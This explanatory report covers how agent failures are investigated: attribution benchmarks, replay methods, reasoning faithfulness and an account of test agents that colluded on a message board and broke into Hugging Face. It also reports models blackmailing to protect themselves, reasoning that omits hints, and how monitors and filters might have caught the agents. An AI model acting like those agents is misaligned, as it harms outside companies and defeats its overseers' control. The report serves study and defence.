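| Method | Share of runs in which it named the labelled step |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% |
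| Best method based on the structure of the run, without a language model | 21% |
| GPT-5.5, the best of the eleven models | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in repeated tests outside the main ranking | 45% to 50% |

This is a large improvement on 2025, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the set-ups differed. GPT-5.5 named the labelled step in 57 of the 126 runs, or 45 percent. With so few runs, the margin of error is about nine points either way, and Zhao and colleagues found no clear difference between GPT-5.5 and the next three models. Asking the models in other ways, such as having them narrow the log down by halves, rarely helped.

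The newest models in the test still gave a different answer from the label about half the time. Some of those differences must be the models' mistakes, but others may be due to errors in the labels.

### Problems with the labels

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that failures often have several plausible causes, and that language models' poor results in earlier tests mostly reflect the limits of the benchmarks. In Lindqvist's case, a model that named step 6 and explained the ignored warning would have helped her, but a test that accepted only step 2 would mark that answer wrong.

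Labels can also make a test too easy. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a method that always names the last step of a run, without reading any of it. On three sets of runs, this method was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time, better than every trained method in the comparison. A GPT-4o judge did worse on every set because it tended to pick an early root cause, while the labels marked the late step where the agent gave up. The runs came from a benchmark that deliberately includes many failures to act, so the result is weak evidence about other collections. In several of those, the labelled step tends to come earlier.

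The wording of a step can also reveal that it is the faulty one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on ALFAgent, a dataset of 311 failed runs. The classifier scored each step separately, so it couldn't follow how one step led to another. It still found the step labelled as faulty in every run, and in 98.4 percent of runs after the researchers deleted recurring phrases. A high score on ALFAgent would therefore be poor evidence that a model can trace a failure through a log.

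Researchers can get firmer labels by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the run fail, which produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known. But an inserted error may look different from one the agent would have made by itself, so models that can find inserted errors may still miss the agent's own.

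For natural failures, labellers usually read the log and judge whether a correction would have worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading alone can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurred in the same run. They cite an earlier study which found that agents often failed to verify their work in successful runs too. If Payroll Helper also ignores warnings in most of its successful runs, the ignored warning at step 6 is weaker evidence of the cause than it first appears.

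### When a corrected run might still fail

An agent samples its output, so after the same correction it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore treats the result of a correction as a distribution of outcomes, rather than as a single success or failure, as the usual definition does.

Suppose someone could restart Payroll Helper's run 100 times from each of the three mistakes, with and without a correction.

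| Step | Successes after a correction | Successes after repeating the original action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| 6 | 85 | 10 | 75 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With the right dates at step 2, the agent can still make a new mistake in the seven steps that follow, so it succeeds only 60 times. At step 9, almost nothing can still go wrong. The third column isn't always zero because the agent sometimes notices its mistake later and recovers.

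The definition now needs a threshold. If p_t is the chance of success after correcting step t, and q_t is the chance after repeating the original action, the decisive step could be the earliest mistake for which:

p_t − q_t ≥ θ

With the threshold θ at 0.5, the decisive step is step 2. At 0.7 it is step 6, and at 0.9 it is step 9. The log doesn't determine which threshold is right. Raising the threshold shifts the choice from early mistakes to steps near the end, where less can go wrong after a correction.

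A labeller who reads the log has to estimate these chances without seeing the other runs. Two careful labellers could agree about every mistake Payroll Helper made and still choose different steps, because one expected the agent to do well after a correction at step 2 and the other didn't.

### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used no labels. They gave 13 current models the logs of 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. For each log, the model chose one step and a replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They did the same with the agent's original action, and scored the model on the difference between the two success rates.

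The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points, with a 95 percent interval from 40 to 63. Kimi K3 and Gemini 4 Argon each raised it by 48 points, GPT-6 Astra by 43 and Claude Fable 5.1 by 36. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. When Canale and Soulis raised that setting for Claude Haiku 5.5, its score rose from 32 to 47.

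The researchers had chosen failures that the agents tended to repeat, but when runs were continued from random steps with nothing changed, the agents still succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. At the steps Grok picked, repeating the original action led to success only about 4.5 percent of the time. This suggests that Grok often found the point where an action had committed the run to failure.

In one run, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. The 13 models gave four kinds of answer.

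| Proposed change | Models | Successes after the change | Successes after the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 5 of 5 for seven models, 4 of 5 for two | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: change the amount of a refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

This real case has the same ambiguity as Lindqvist's. The earliest change that usually worked was at step 34, but changing the email nine steps later worked more reliably, though that difference is uncertain with only five continuations each. The change at step 42 appears to have made things worse, yet a scoring system that accepted near misses would have counted it as correct because it was only one step away from the most popular answer.

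Using labels would also have changed the ranking of the models. If Canale and Soulis had labelled the step that most of the other models chose as the faulty one, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first instead of eighth. It picked that step most often, but several other models proposed repairs that worked more often.

Always naming the last step worked well on the three earlier sets of runs but badly here. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step, its score fell from 45 to 28.

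These results show that bad labels are not the only cause of low scores. Even the best model left many runs unrepaired, and five of the 62 were not repaired by any model. But the test is narrower than a search for causes. Some failures may need two corrections, and a model can understand a failure well without finding a single action that reverses it. A repair made long after the original mistake can also work, as asking Lindqvist a question at step 9 would have.

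### Using models to triage a company's logs

Models do better on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* covers failed runs on a software engineering benchmark and asks whether the fault lay with the agent or with the task, for example because a test was defective. It measures agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. Human labellers reached a kappa of 0.929, which would mean agreement in about 96 percent of cases if there were only two equally common labels. The best automated set-up used GPT-5.2 Codex, now an older model, and reached 0.833, or about 92 percent on the same assumption. This set-up could read the log and run code and tests in a sandbox, though sandbox access didn't help every model.

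Weaker models were biased towards blaming the task, and they wrote plausible defences of the agent. If Lindqvist's company used such a model, it might conclude that her request was unclear and tell staff to write better requests, while Payroll Helper went on ignoring warnings. Random mistakes would partly cancel out in the company's monthly figures, but with this bias its engineers would work on the wrong problem every month.

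For finding the exact step, a model can still save time if someone checks its answers. Suppose a person needs 35 minutes to read a log and five minutes to check the step a model has named, and the model is right half the time. If the person reads the whole log whenever the model is wrong, the average is:

5 + 0.5 × 35 = 22.5 minutes

That saves about a third of the work, but it assumes the person can recognise a wrong answer in five minutes. The email about Payroll Helper's wrong total really was a mistake, so a checker could easily accept step 9 and never look back to step 2. That would save even more work, but it would leave a wrong entry in the company's records.

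Asking the model again is an easy but weak check. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same 62 logs a second time, it chose the same step in 74 percent of them. An answer that changes deserves less trust, but the model may also repeat the same mistake each time.

The tests also give models several advantages that a company may not have. The 13 models in Canale and Soulis's test knew that every run had failed. A company may not notice for weeks that Payroll Helper got an overtime total wrong, and until then the log looks like any other. In a second test, models watched runs in progress without knowing how they would end, and could replace one of the agent's actions. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate of the failing runs by 31 percentage points, compared with 45 when it read the finished logs. It often stepped in early to make the agent look something up, and the agent could still repeat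 its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference between them.

A company's logs may also be less complete. According to Canale and Soulis, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* showed that full records of a run improve failure attribution. A model given only Claude Code's default records of Marek's session, which omit his prompts and the command, could still name a step as the faulty one with apparent confidence.

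Security investigations carry a risk that these tests don't cover, because Canale and Soulis studied agents that made honest mistakes. A log of a prompt injection attack contains the attacker's instructions, and a model that reads the log may follow them too. A company that uses a model for this work should give it no tools that could do harm, and should have a person read the original text before clearing or blaming an agent.

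## Repeated runs and stated reasons as evidence of why

A complete log can show which step went wrong without explaining why. When Marek's coding agent ran refresh-test-data and copied real salaries into a test folder, the request behind the command was only "Try again". Suppose the company had saved the full text of every request to the model, and an investigator finds a line in the project's instruction file that recommends the command whenever the payroll tests fail. The model received that line, along with several thousand others, before it issued the command. The investigator can test whether the line led the agent to run the command by running the agent again with and without it. If someone saved the agent's reasoning text, which a model writes before it answers or acts, the investigator can also look there for a reason.

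### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Reruns are harder to interpret because the same input can give different outputs, even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces most of this variation to how busy the server is.

The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The difference is harmless in a biography, but in an agent's run the same kind of split could determine which of two tool calls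 the agent makes.

The variation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the 0.1 is lost and the result is 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. A model's token scores depend on a huge number of such sums.

Repeated runs differ mainly because the server processes requests in groups, called batches, whose size varies. Batch size affects how the software divides up the additions, and so how it rounds. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can determine which one scores higher. Other people using the same service can therefore affect what Marek's agent does, although it never receives their text. Engineers often blame the chips, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in a different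 order each time. The lab found that this isn't the main cause, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave exactly the same result every time.

The lab's solution is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The method is slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model on one graphics processor, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the solution and 42 seconds with an improved one. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, added the method to their software, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

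The remedy works only if the hardware and software stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses. Models that write long reasoning are especially sensitive, because a tiny early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning. A company that runs its own model can control these conditions, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider. *Causal Agent Replay* notes that some current models don't accept a temperature setting. Its software therefore reports how often a replay chose the same action as the original run, and doesn't guarantee an exact copy.

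Even an exact copy wouldn't explain much. If the agent ran refresh-test-data in 1,000 replays out of 1,000, the investigator would know that the result was repeatable, but would have to change something between runs to learn which part of the input produced it.

### What a company has to save

A useful rerun needs more than the prompt.

| What to save | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version | A new version may have different habits, and nobody outside the provider can rerun a hosted version that the provider has withdrawn |
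| Settings | The temperature and similar settings change the probabilities; a saved seed can repeat the random draws where the provider supports it |
| Full model context | The standing instructions, tool descriptions, files and earlier conversation can all affect the next action |
| Tool results | The same search may return something different today |
| State of outside systems | An agent that takes a new route will ask for things the original run never requested |
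| Hardware and serving software | An exact replay needs the same arithmetic |

Even full logging may not capture everything on this list. Anthropic removes reasoning text from the requests that Claude Code saves, so a context rebuilt from them would lack any reasoning the model had received from earlier steps, and the rerun would start from slightly different text.

If the investigator reran Marek's session with working tools, the agent might copy the salaries again. Investigators usually avoid this by replacing the tools with stand-ins that return the recorded results. *Causal Agent Replay* uses stand-ins in its demonstrations and does not cover tools with real side effects.

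However, recorded results soon stop being useful once a rerun departs from the original. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web-navigating agent's original first choice from its options and let it continue. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28 percent of the time. The pages they had reached shared only about half of their combined vocabulary. A recording of the first run would have lacked responses to many of the second run's requests. To rerun a whole job, a company needs a working copy of its systems that it can restore to an earlier moment, like the simulated shop that Canale and Soulis used to test repairs.

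*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids this by studying one decision at a time. The method keeps everything before the decision unchanged, edits only the text the model receives at that point, and compares samples of what the model does next. The researchers chose it partly because a full rerun may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. It suits Marek's case because the investigator wants to know why the model asked for one command. The tool call doesn't have to run, so no salary data moves. The method can't show whether the agent would have reached the same data by another route a few steps later.

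### How many reruns are enough

Before editing anything, the investigator can repeat the original decision to see how often the model asks for refresh-test-data. If it does so with probability p each time, the chance that n reruns all miss it is:

(1 − p)^n

With a 2 percent chance per run, 50 reruns miss the command 0.98^50 = 36 percent of the time. An investigator who stopped there could easily conclude that the log was wrong, or that someone other than the agent had run the command. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the number of reruns has to satisfy:

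n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.02 this gives 148.3, so the investigator needs 149.

| Chance per run | Chance that 50 reruns all miss it | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.01% | 14 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Marek's model call cost $0.06, so repeating that one decision 149 times would cost about $9. Repeating a whole run of 40 calls 149 times, at the same price per call, would cost about $358.

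An action that is hard to reproduce can still be common in use. An agent that runs 400 sessions a day, with a 2 percent chance of a certain mistake in each, will make that mistake about eight times a day. Fifty reruns without the mistake are consistent with a true rate of up to about 5.8 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, so they don't show that the agent is safe.

### With and without the suspect line

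Suppose the investigator samples the decision 50 times with the line from the instruction file, and 50 times with a neutral line of the same length in its place. The neutral line matters because deleting text also shortens the context and shifts everything after it. The results below are invented.

| Context | Asked for refresh-test-data | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original line | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
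| Neutral line | 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.4% to 10% |

A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The line makes the command far more likely, at least for this model in this context.

Of 100 runs started from Marek's context on the morning he typed "Try again", about 60 would include the command. Without the line, about two of the 100 would still include it. Even if both of those were among the 60, the other 58, or 97 percent of the 60, would have depended on the line. If the true rates were 46 and 10 percent, which is close to the least favourable case the samples allow, the figure would be 36 out of 46, or 78 percent. So the line very probably made the difference in Marek's run. But that run could have been one of the few that would have included the command anyway, and no number of reruns can rule this out.

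*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to examine a single run. To choose each token, the sampling software adds a random number to every candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the software saves those random numbers, it can later replay the run with an edited prompt and the same numbers. The replay gives an answer about that run instead of a rate across many runs. But this requires control of the sampling software, which customers of hosted models generally don't have. The answer also depends partly on the sampling method, since another method with the same token probabilities could give a different result.

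Replacing one possible cause can fail to reveal its effect if another cause can produce the same behaviour. If a code comment also recommends refresh-test-data, the model might find the command in either place, so the investigator would need to replace both lines. Other failures happen only when two mistakes occur together, which makes it unclear how to divide the blame. *Causal Agent Replay* divides it with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much each step adds across all the orders in which the steps could be considered. In one simulated run, the failure needed two steps to go wrong, and each had a 30 percent chance of going wrong again if the software redrew it. Failure was certain when both steps were kept as they happened, and its probability fell to 9 percent when both were redrawn. Each step was therefore responsible for half of the 91-point difference,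 or 45.5 percentage points. The software estimated 44 and 45, and almost nothing for a third step that played no part. This shows that the arithmetic works when the answer is known, but working out what happened in a real agent's run is harder.

Redrawing an early step can also mislead, because it redraws every later step too, including the one that mattered. A harmless first step may then appear to have caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore picks the latest step at which a redraw still clearly changes the outcome. Most tests of failure attribution instead use the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run, so the two methods could pick different steps from the same log.

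A similar comparison can serve as a defence while an agent is working. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a system that replays a step without carrying out any action, using the original or a neutral version of the user's request and the original or a cleaned version of the tool result. In the replays, Microsoft's hypothetical email agent might still propose to send the documents when the user's request was neutral, but stop when the web page was cleaned. The page would then be the likely cause of the proposal. The company would learn this before the documents left, but each step it checked would need several extra model calls.

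### What reasoning text leaves out

Reading the reasoning text takes much less work than hundreds of reruns. Researchers call the text faithful if it records what actually influenced the answer, and many have tested this by introducing an influence and checking whether the text mentions it.

The best-known test is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to that option, they checked whether its reasoning text acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the acknowledgement rates from this test as 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of honesty. When training had taught models to exploit a hint for reward,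 they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases a model changed its answer to the hinted one, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models and also varied by kind of hint. Larger models didn't reliably acknowledge hints more often.

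| What the hint told the model | Share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

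The sixth kind moved the hinted option to the top of the list, and it changed too few answers for a fair comparison.

These rates are less reliable than they look. Young asked each question once with each hint and once without, at temperature zero, so some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. The rates also depend heavily on the scoring method. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that faithfulness isn't a fixed property of a model that a single number can capture. For the hint about the professor, a method that relied mainly on keywords gave 97.3 percent because it counted almost any mention of the professor. A second method, which asked a model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 53.9 percent on the same texts. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one method and seventh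 under the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent under the stricter method, almost twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

In Young's rough keyword count, the reasoning text mentioned the hint about 87.5 percent of the time, but the final answer did so only about 28.6 percent. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A company that stores an agent's replies but not its reasoning would miss most of these mentions. Many providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

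### Influences that arrive through a tool

In these tests the hint came with the question, whereas an agent gets much of its text from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models for advice on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and supplied information about the user's leanings either in the user's message or as the same text returned by a tool. They counted only cases in which the model took no firm side without this information.

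When answers followed the user's leanings, the reasoning of all 15 models recorded a decision to tailor them less often if information about those leanings came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The reasoning also recorded such a decision less often when the models had to infer the leanings from raw emails or notes than when a summary described them outright.

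For an investigator, the most important number is the share of all answers that follow the information with no record of it:

unrecorded = followed × (1 − recorded)

Suppose a model follows the user's leanings in half of its answers, whether it learns them from the user's message or from a tool. If this influence appears in its stated reasoning 80 percent of the time when the source is the message and 40 percent when it is a tool, then the share of all answers with unstated influence is 10 percent for the message and 30 percent for the tool.

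Instructions to the models helped only a little. Asking them to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15 models. For at least one of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the model's reasoning became less complete about the user's message. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

Gema and colleagues tested opinions, using a single tool call they wrote themselves, so their rates don't carry over to an agent's commands. The direction of their result is still a problem for investigators, because hidden instructions usually turn up in instruction files, web pages and emails, which generally reach the model through tools. If Marek's agent had opened the instruction file with a tool and its reasoning never mentioned the line, the omission would be weak evidence that the line had no effect.

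### When a task needs written working

The main reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is that a model may leave out a simple hint because it can use the hint without writing anything down. METR suggests treating reasoning text as a scratchpad rather than the model's account of itself. If a task is too hard for the model without a scratchpad, the important steps have to appear there in some form.

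To test this, METR gave three models maths problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, together with clues to the answers. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to an email thread in which the answer was the solution to a brainteaser plus four. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written working. The reasoning plausibly hid the working and failed to mention the clue in only three runs, and METR thinks that even those may be labelling errors. By contrast, the clues that METR copied from Anthropic's test were so easy that every model could use them without written working.

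METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the first model had used it. o3 caught 99.3 percent of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of honest solutions. It did almost as well on the easiest clues, because reasoning that never mentions using a clue can still look odd, for example when a correct answer appears without steps leading to it.

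The two sets of results are compatible, and together they suggest that reasoning text is more likely to show why an agent acted when the action took several steps to work out. An agent can follow the instruction "If the payroll tests fail, run refresh-test-data" without any working, so the instruction could easily be missing from the reasoning text. A plan to copy the salaries in small portions and stay below an alert threshold would take several steps of working, and some trace of it would probably appear.

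METR's evidence has its own limits, since it comes from 2025 models solving maths problems under an unusual prompt that pushed them to use the clues. Newer models' reasoning may be harder to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, based largely on tests that told the model to evade monitoring.

### Testing a reason the model gave

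Reasoning text can also include a reason that had little effect on the action. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an employee, apparently to protect themselves. The models' reasoning often includes sentences about their own survival, which a reader would naturally take as the motive. To check this, the researchers took 20 examples that ended in blackmail from each of four models, removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time, and had the model continue from that point 100 times.

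Models often repeat an idea after someone deletes it, so the researchers kept resampling until it stopped reappearing. Sentences about survival were gone after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the employee about his affair, had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival looks more like a rationalisation than a cause. An investigator who quoted those sentences as the motive would probably have been wrong, even though the model wrote them before it acted.

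Investigators who use this method should let the model write the replacement text, because sentences that the researchers wrote had small and unstable effects, while alternatives that the model had produced in the same place had larger ones. This requires restarting the model in the middle of its reasoning, which is easy with an open-weight model but often impossible with a hosted one.

The same team studied influences that the text never mentions. They took reasoning that a model wrote after seeing a hint it did not mention, and gave increasingly long portions of it to the same model without the hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the portions grew. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had biased many small decisions, such as whether to stop and reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in hinted reasoning.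 *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) likewise finds that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned, and that models mentioned hints more often under higher token limits, up to 90 percent of the time in some settings. If an operator limits reasoning to save money, some reasons may be missing only because of that limit.

### Asking the agent afterwards

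An explanation requested after the event is a different kind of evidence from the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. The reasoning text becomes part of the context the model uses to generate the action, so it could have influenced that action. A later explanation couldn't have, because it comes from a new model call made afterwards, which starts from the transcript and the investigator's question. If the software has dropped the original reasoning from the context, the model has to explain the action without it.

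Suppose Lindqvist asks her assistant why it sent the original Harbour Print invoice to accounts rather than the corrected one, and it answers that the original came first in the search results. That is sensible, but a colleague who had read only the transcript might have suggested it too. The wording of the question can also steer the answer. If she asks whether the email about the correction was unclear, the assistant may well agree that it was. It may also give a different reason the next time she asks.

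Researchers have mostly tested reasoning that comes before an answer, but some of their findings suggest caution about explanations given after an action too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each answer with different reasoning. For instance, it may answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Each argument may look sound by itself. A model that can do this can also produce a plausible defence of whatever an agent has already done.

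Explanations are still useful as leads. Getting one takes a single model call, and it may point to a passage that the investigator had overlooked. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a practical standard for judging them. A second model reads a question and the first model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the first model will answer a changed version of the question. A good explanation should make the prediction more accurate.

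Lindqvist's company can apply the same standard. If the order of the search results was the reason, reversing it should make the assistant send the original less often. Suppose the assistant sent the original in 30 of 100 reruns from the unchanged context. A drop to five of 100 with the order reversed would support the explanation. If the figure stays near 30, the order probably wasn't the reason, and the company would gain little by re-sorting the results.

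## The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion

An investigator can rerun an agent only if its model is still available. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then restricted access to the model behind most of the attack, so outside investigators had to explain the agents' behaviour mainly from transcripts and messages.

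### The incident in brief

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent has to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called the flag. OpenAI intended tens of thousands of agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could all install software from the same package server, Artifactory. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't expose the flag. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass, noticed one another's activity on the server and began leaving messages there.

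METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an inquiry by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence. Nearly all the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

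According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, then exploited flaws in the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its dataset-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's staff and security tools detected the agents several times before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a message on Artifactory asking others for a missing file, and other agents soon added their own messages.

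| Date | Signal | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about network scanning | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 4 to 5 July | Heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable | Responders opened a security incident, found an unauthorised administrator-level takeover and rebuilt the server; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
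| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |

On 27 June the responders already knew the important facts: which test was responsible, that its agents were exchanging messages, and that the agents were using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. They still judged that the run could continue, so better logs would probably not have changed the outcome.

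Responders investigated the July outage and treated it as a security incident, though it could have passed for an ordinary overload. But they concentrated on the server, closing the route to administrator access and removing the shared password from new runs. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or how much the messages mattered. Other staff had identified the board eight days earlier. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt server.

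Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own report concedes only that some early signals could, with hindsight, have led to an earlier response. The June alert supports Axios's conclusion, because OpenAI's staff investigated it and then let the run continue.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, 69 days after the first message on the board and 23 days after the June alert. An agent had first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July, a little over eight days before the alert that started OpenAI's response. Eight days is short compared with the 18 months that the Australian Signals Directorate says discovery can take, but these agents went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several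 groups of Hugging Face's machines in less than 13 hours.

### How two companies matched their records

Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July. OpenAI describes this activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, and OpenAI might have taken longer to learn of its part in the break-in.

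While cleaning up, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outsider's account on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

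The companies had no common log, so they relied on values that appeared in both sets of records, much as Graeber used token identifiers to connect three entries about one email. Any one match could have had another explanation. For example, an intruder could have taken over OpenAI's server and used it as a relay, or several people could have used the same leaked credential. Together, the matches gave OpenAI good reason to search its own records for the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

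Before the break-in, on 10 July, Hugging Face's systems rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server, according to METR. But a company that hosts AI models can expect automated traffic from AI companies. The agents also sent requests through a machine that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and the network address on those requests would have pointed to Modal. A log of account names would have listed the people whose credentials the agents were using rather than the agents.

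### Would newer monitoring have caught it?

Since the incident, OpenAI has extended a system that uses AI to check agents' reasoning text and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI says the version now in use would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR and Redwood did not check this claim. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether its safeguards worked.

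The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly that they were going beyond their task. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and gave no false alarm rate.

OpenAI also says that its "auto-review" feature, in which another model checks risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested, though it calls those experiments preliminary. METR thought the filters OpenAI normally uses to block dangerous hacking requests would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but OpenAI had switched them off to measure the models' full abilities.

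OpenAI's new procedure may matter more than its new software, because an earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The alert on 27 June was genuine, so under this rule the responders would have had to pause the run, however harmless they thought it was.

### Six days at OpenAI

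METR and Redwood's team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning text and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The inquiry addressed seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including their instructions, their reasoning and whether they had concealed anything. It officially covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the team to look only at that last week. The inquiry's scope excluded the May warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response.

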